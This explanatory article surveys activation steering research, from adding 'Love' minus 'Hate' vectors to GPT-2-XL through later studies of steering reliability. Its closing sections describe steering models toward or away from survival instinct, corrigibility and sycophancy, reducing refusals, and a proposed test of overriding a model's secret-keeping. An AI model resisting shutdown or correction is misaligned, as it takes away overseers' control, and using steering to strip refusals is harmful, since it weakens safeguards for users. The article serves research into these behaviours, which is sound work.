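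One reader of the statistics thought that the mouse's divided behaviour came from its narrow training, and that it would simply have learned to find cheese if the cheese had appeared on 25 squares scattered over the maze. The team answered that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area sometimes went to the corner, but they agreed that scattered cheese had a good chance of producing something closer to a single, general cheese goal. This is consistent with shard theory, in which an agent's goals come from whatever accompanied reward in training, because the cheese and the corner had always occurred together in this mouse's training.

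## What did the team find when it steered GPT-2-XL?

The team found that it could change the topic and tone of GPT-2-XL's writing by adding activations from one short text while the network processed another. The network normally continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult. After the researchers added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They picked this example from 30 attempts, partly to avoid profanity, and chose most of the others in their May 2023 post from three attempts each. Researchers have since tested refined versions of the method on much newer models, where a well-written prompt usually works better than steering.

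### How activation addition works

With the marker in front, "I love dogs" becomes four tokens. Each token has a column of 1,600 activations, called its residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that stream. Information can pass from one token's stream to those of later tokens, but not to those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

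The team called its method activation addition. It has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the network on each prompt and record the residual streams just before a chosen layer, for example layer 6.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first and multiply the difference by a coefficient, for example 5.
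4. Run the network on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the result to the streams there, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The new streams are *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋), where *h* represents the streams of the user's prompt at that layer, *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the two recordings, and *c* is the coefficient.

The post illustrates this with an imaginary network whose streams hold one number each. Just before layer 6, the streams for "I love dogs" are −10, 20, 35 and 5. The prompt "wedding" gives −10 for the marker and 36 for the word. With a coefficient of 1 and no second prompt, the researchers add −10 and 36 to two neighbouring streams:

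| | Marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Vector at the front | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Vector in the middle | −10 | 10 | 71 | 5 |
| Vector at the end | −10 | 20 | 25 | 41 |

A coefficient of 2 would add −20 and 72 instead.

With a real pair of prompts, the marker's part of the vector is zero, because nothing comes before the marker. Its stream is therefore the same in every run, and the subtraction cancels it. The team also found that pairs steered better than single prompts. "Love" without "Hate", for example, left the completions hostile. But a reader who compared the two versions blind found little difference, rating plain "Love" more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times.

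### Thiergart's position experiment

Thiergart tested where to add a steering vector in the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". She made the vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "wedding", and added it before layer 6 with a coefficient of 1. Over 100 completions for each position, the completions averaged 0.70 wedding words with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The text was coherent for the front and middle positions, but adding the vector at the end often broke the grammar where the prompt met the completion.

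The last token of the prompt is "said", and the network computes the first new word from its stream. A vector added at the end changes that stream directly, so the wedding content strongly influences the next word. The team guessed that this leaves the network no time to recover from the change. With a coefficient of 4, the five most likely words after "said" were "party", "ceremony", "dress", "with" and "photographer". A reader noticed that all of these could follow "wedding". The network was predicting what comes after "wedding", and "said" had little effect. A vector added at the front does not directly change the last stream, and later tokens pick up the wedding content through the layers' normal computation.

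The broken grammar is the better supported of the two findings, because the word probabilities show its cause fairly directly. The rise from 0.70 to 0.87 could be chance. Its standard error would be about 0.13 if wedding words appeared independently, and is probably larger because one wedding word tends to be followed by others. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the team said it wanted to try more prompts and larger samples. The paper that grew out of the post, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), repeats the conclusion about position but adds the vector at the front in all its own experiments.

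### Did steering damage the network?

A vector that made GPT-2-XL write "wedding" over and over would score well on a word count, so the team also measured perplexity. This is a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

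The team had GPT-4 write about trends in the wedding industry and the shipping industry. They measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without steering, then divided the first figure by the second. They also compared the vector to a simple prompt that put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

| Sentences | Perplexity ratio with the vector | Perplexity ratio with the extra word |
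|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The extra word and the vector improved the network's predictions about weddings by a similar amount. The extra word made its predictions about shipping 13% worse, while the vector did almost no harm. This is good evidence that the vector does something other than insert a word, but it doesn't show that steering beats prompting in general. As the team pointed out, anyone who wanted text about weddings would write a proper instruction.

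These figures come from a mild intervention before layer 16, with a coefficient of 1. Damage at that layer began above a coefficient of 3, and vectors added before layer 9 made the shipping predictions noticeably worse even at a coefficient of 1. Several of the best-known examples used coefficients between 5 and 15, and the team accepted that some of these had probably harmed the network's abilities.

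As another control, the team tested a vector of random numbers, scaled to the size of a vector made from "Anger" and "Calm", and saw no obvious effect on the text. At ten times that size, the text did change, in one case referring to Shrek as "she", but it stayed about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector shifted the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, yet only the anger vector made the text angrier, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

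### What the team could not do

The team tried for about an hour to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French, but failed. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English sentences about an animal called an "appell". A reader later combined 56 additions, made from sentences that began in English and ended in French, and got the smaller GPT-2 to write text that looked like French but made no sense. This was partly due to the smaller model's limited ability, since it could not write proper French without steering either.

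Steering with conditional instructions also failed. The team made a vector from a sentence about always following the word "goose" with a scream, and the network produced garbled text about dying. Steering could bring a sentence's content into the output but not make the network follow it as a rule. This fits Turner's view that a vector can only activate circuitry the network has already developed in training.

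Other failures were harder to explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though the two vectors were similar in size. Small changes to a vector about the Eiffel Tower being in Rome also made it much less effective.

### Was the method new?

Thiergart's biographies credit her with helping to pioneer activation steering, though steering vectors predate the team's work. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues added such vectors to the smallest GPT-2. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, until adding the vector made the network produce a chosen sentence. They also changed the sentiment of sentences by arithmetic on these vectors. Researchers working on image generators had used subtraction even earlier. In 2016, one of them made a "smile vector"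 by subtracting the average unsmiling face from the average smiling one.

The team cited this work and claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding activation vectors found without optimisation. That claim seems fair. According to Turner and colleagues, Kenneth Li and others independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful, but theirs first trains simple classifiers to choose where to intervene. "Pioneered" is therefore accurate for the version without optimisation but too generous for activation steering as a whole.

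Avoiding optimisation saves time and makes the results more informative. Gradient descent can find a vector that exploits some peculiarity of the network, but subtracting "Hate" from "Love" can only work if the network already represents something like that contrast, in roughly the same direction for many different texts.

### The later paper

The current version of the paper, from October 2024, adds two authors and tests the method on newer models. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues had models continue 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. The love vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, from 0.134 to 0.112. It lowered the score of the more recent LLaMA-3 only from 0.114 to 0.108. Prompting raised OPT's score to 0.200, but this was a weak baseline because Meta had not trained OPT to follow instructions.

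In another experiment, the models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Activation addition raised LLaMA-3's success at turning negative reviews positive from 42% to 67%, the best result in the comparison. That lead depends partly on the choice of model, because the strongest rival method ran on the older OPT, where it reached 62% and activation addition reached 56%. The rival's text was much less fluent, though activation addition also reduced fluency, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 on the paper's measure.

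The wedding vector had almost no effect on GPT-2-XL's answers to nearly 30,000 factual prompts. Turner and colleagues did not test the effect on reasoning. When they tried their original examples on the first LLaMA model, the vectors for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding talk of people getting hurt did not work.

### How reliable is steering?

Most later work uses contrastive activation addition, which Turner helped to develop. It averages the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, so accidental features of any one pair matter less. The results still vary a great deal. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested the method on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. A shorter paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports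 that steering had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions.

Braun found two measurements that predict where steering will work, which are how closely the differences from separate pairs point in the same direction and how well examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also found that simple measures of separation predict success, even after they allowed for differences between layers and datasets. Turner had expected the main difficulty to be finding the right pair of inputs, but Braun thinks a single direction is a poor approximation of how models represent some behaviours, in which case no choice of inputs would give a reliable vector.

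Turner also had difficulty with steering at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja used vectors trained by optimisation to try to make Gemini more truthful. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 16%, while putting 256 solved examples in the prompt raised it by only 4%. On the next version, the score was 92.6% with the vector and 95% with the examples. An apparent improvement on a second test came from reversed answer labels. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project. The early success seems to have depended on a model that made poor use of examples in its prompt.

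The broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Methods without optimisation generally did worst. On the smaller model, a vector made by subtracting average activations raised the score for expressing a concept by 0.31 on a two-point scale, while a prompt raised it by 0.96 and did less harm to relevance and fluency.

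Some results are more favourable to steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and it beat prompting on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Yang and colleagues confirmed that this method expresses concepts strongly, but found that it had larger side effects than prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that activation steering could match or beat prompting on broadly defined behaviours but did much worse on more specific ones.

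Combining vectors has also proved harder than the team's early trials suggested. In 2023 the love and wedding vectors seemed to work together in a few quick tests. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors in combinations of up to four and found that, as more were combined, the text showed the intended traits less well and became less coherent. Many vectors also lost much of their effect when the task changed to writing summaries or emails.

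### Goals, or only topic and tone?

Turner and colleagues speculate that activation addition changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", but their measurements do not test this. The team counted wedding words and scored sentiment and toxicity, which are properties of the text. A network can write angrily or write about weddings without pursuing any goal. The maze had a destination, so there the team could at least see whether the mouse went somewhere else.

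The team knew that the effects might be superficial. It had first called the technique "algebraic value editing". When a reader objected that the name was pretentious because nobody knows what a model's values are, Turner replied that he had dropped it for that reason.

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda later used a sparse autoencoder to break the team's vectors into interpretable features. The most active feature in the anger vector clearly represented anger, and adding it alone produced more angry text than the full vector did for the same damage to the network's predictions. So the team had found a real representation of anger, mixed with a lot of irrelevant material. The wedding vector was harder to interpret. Many of its features stood for single words such as "talk" and "about", plural endings or the spaces used as padding. A vector built only from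 the features that made sense worked worse than the original, while removing the features for spaces improved it.

A better test of goals would give the model a task. Tristan Hume, an AI researcher, suggested telling a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, then adding a vector for being unable to keep secrets. If the model revealed the secret in many different situations, the vector would have overridden an aim the model was otherwise pursuing. Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

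Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, addressed the question more directly by steering four newer models on seven behaviours. Two of these, survival instinct and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), sound like goals. Raj limited the strength of each vector to protect the models' scores on three general benchmarks. Across all the behaviours, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points on new questions, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. When the models were allowed to lose up to three points per benchmark, 40 of 55 interventions both worked and stayed within that limit on new questions.

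These results came from choices between two written answers, and the effects carried over unevenly to free text. Steering made models more or less sycophantic as intended. It could reduce refusals but not increase them, and it slightly increased hallucination whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Raj did not run the free-text test for survival instinct or corrigibility. A vector that makes a model choose the answer in which an AI resists shutdown may change how the model answers such questions without changing what it would do.
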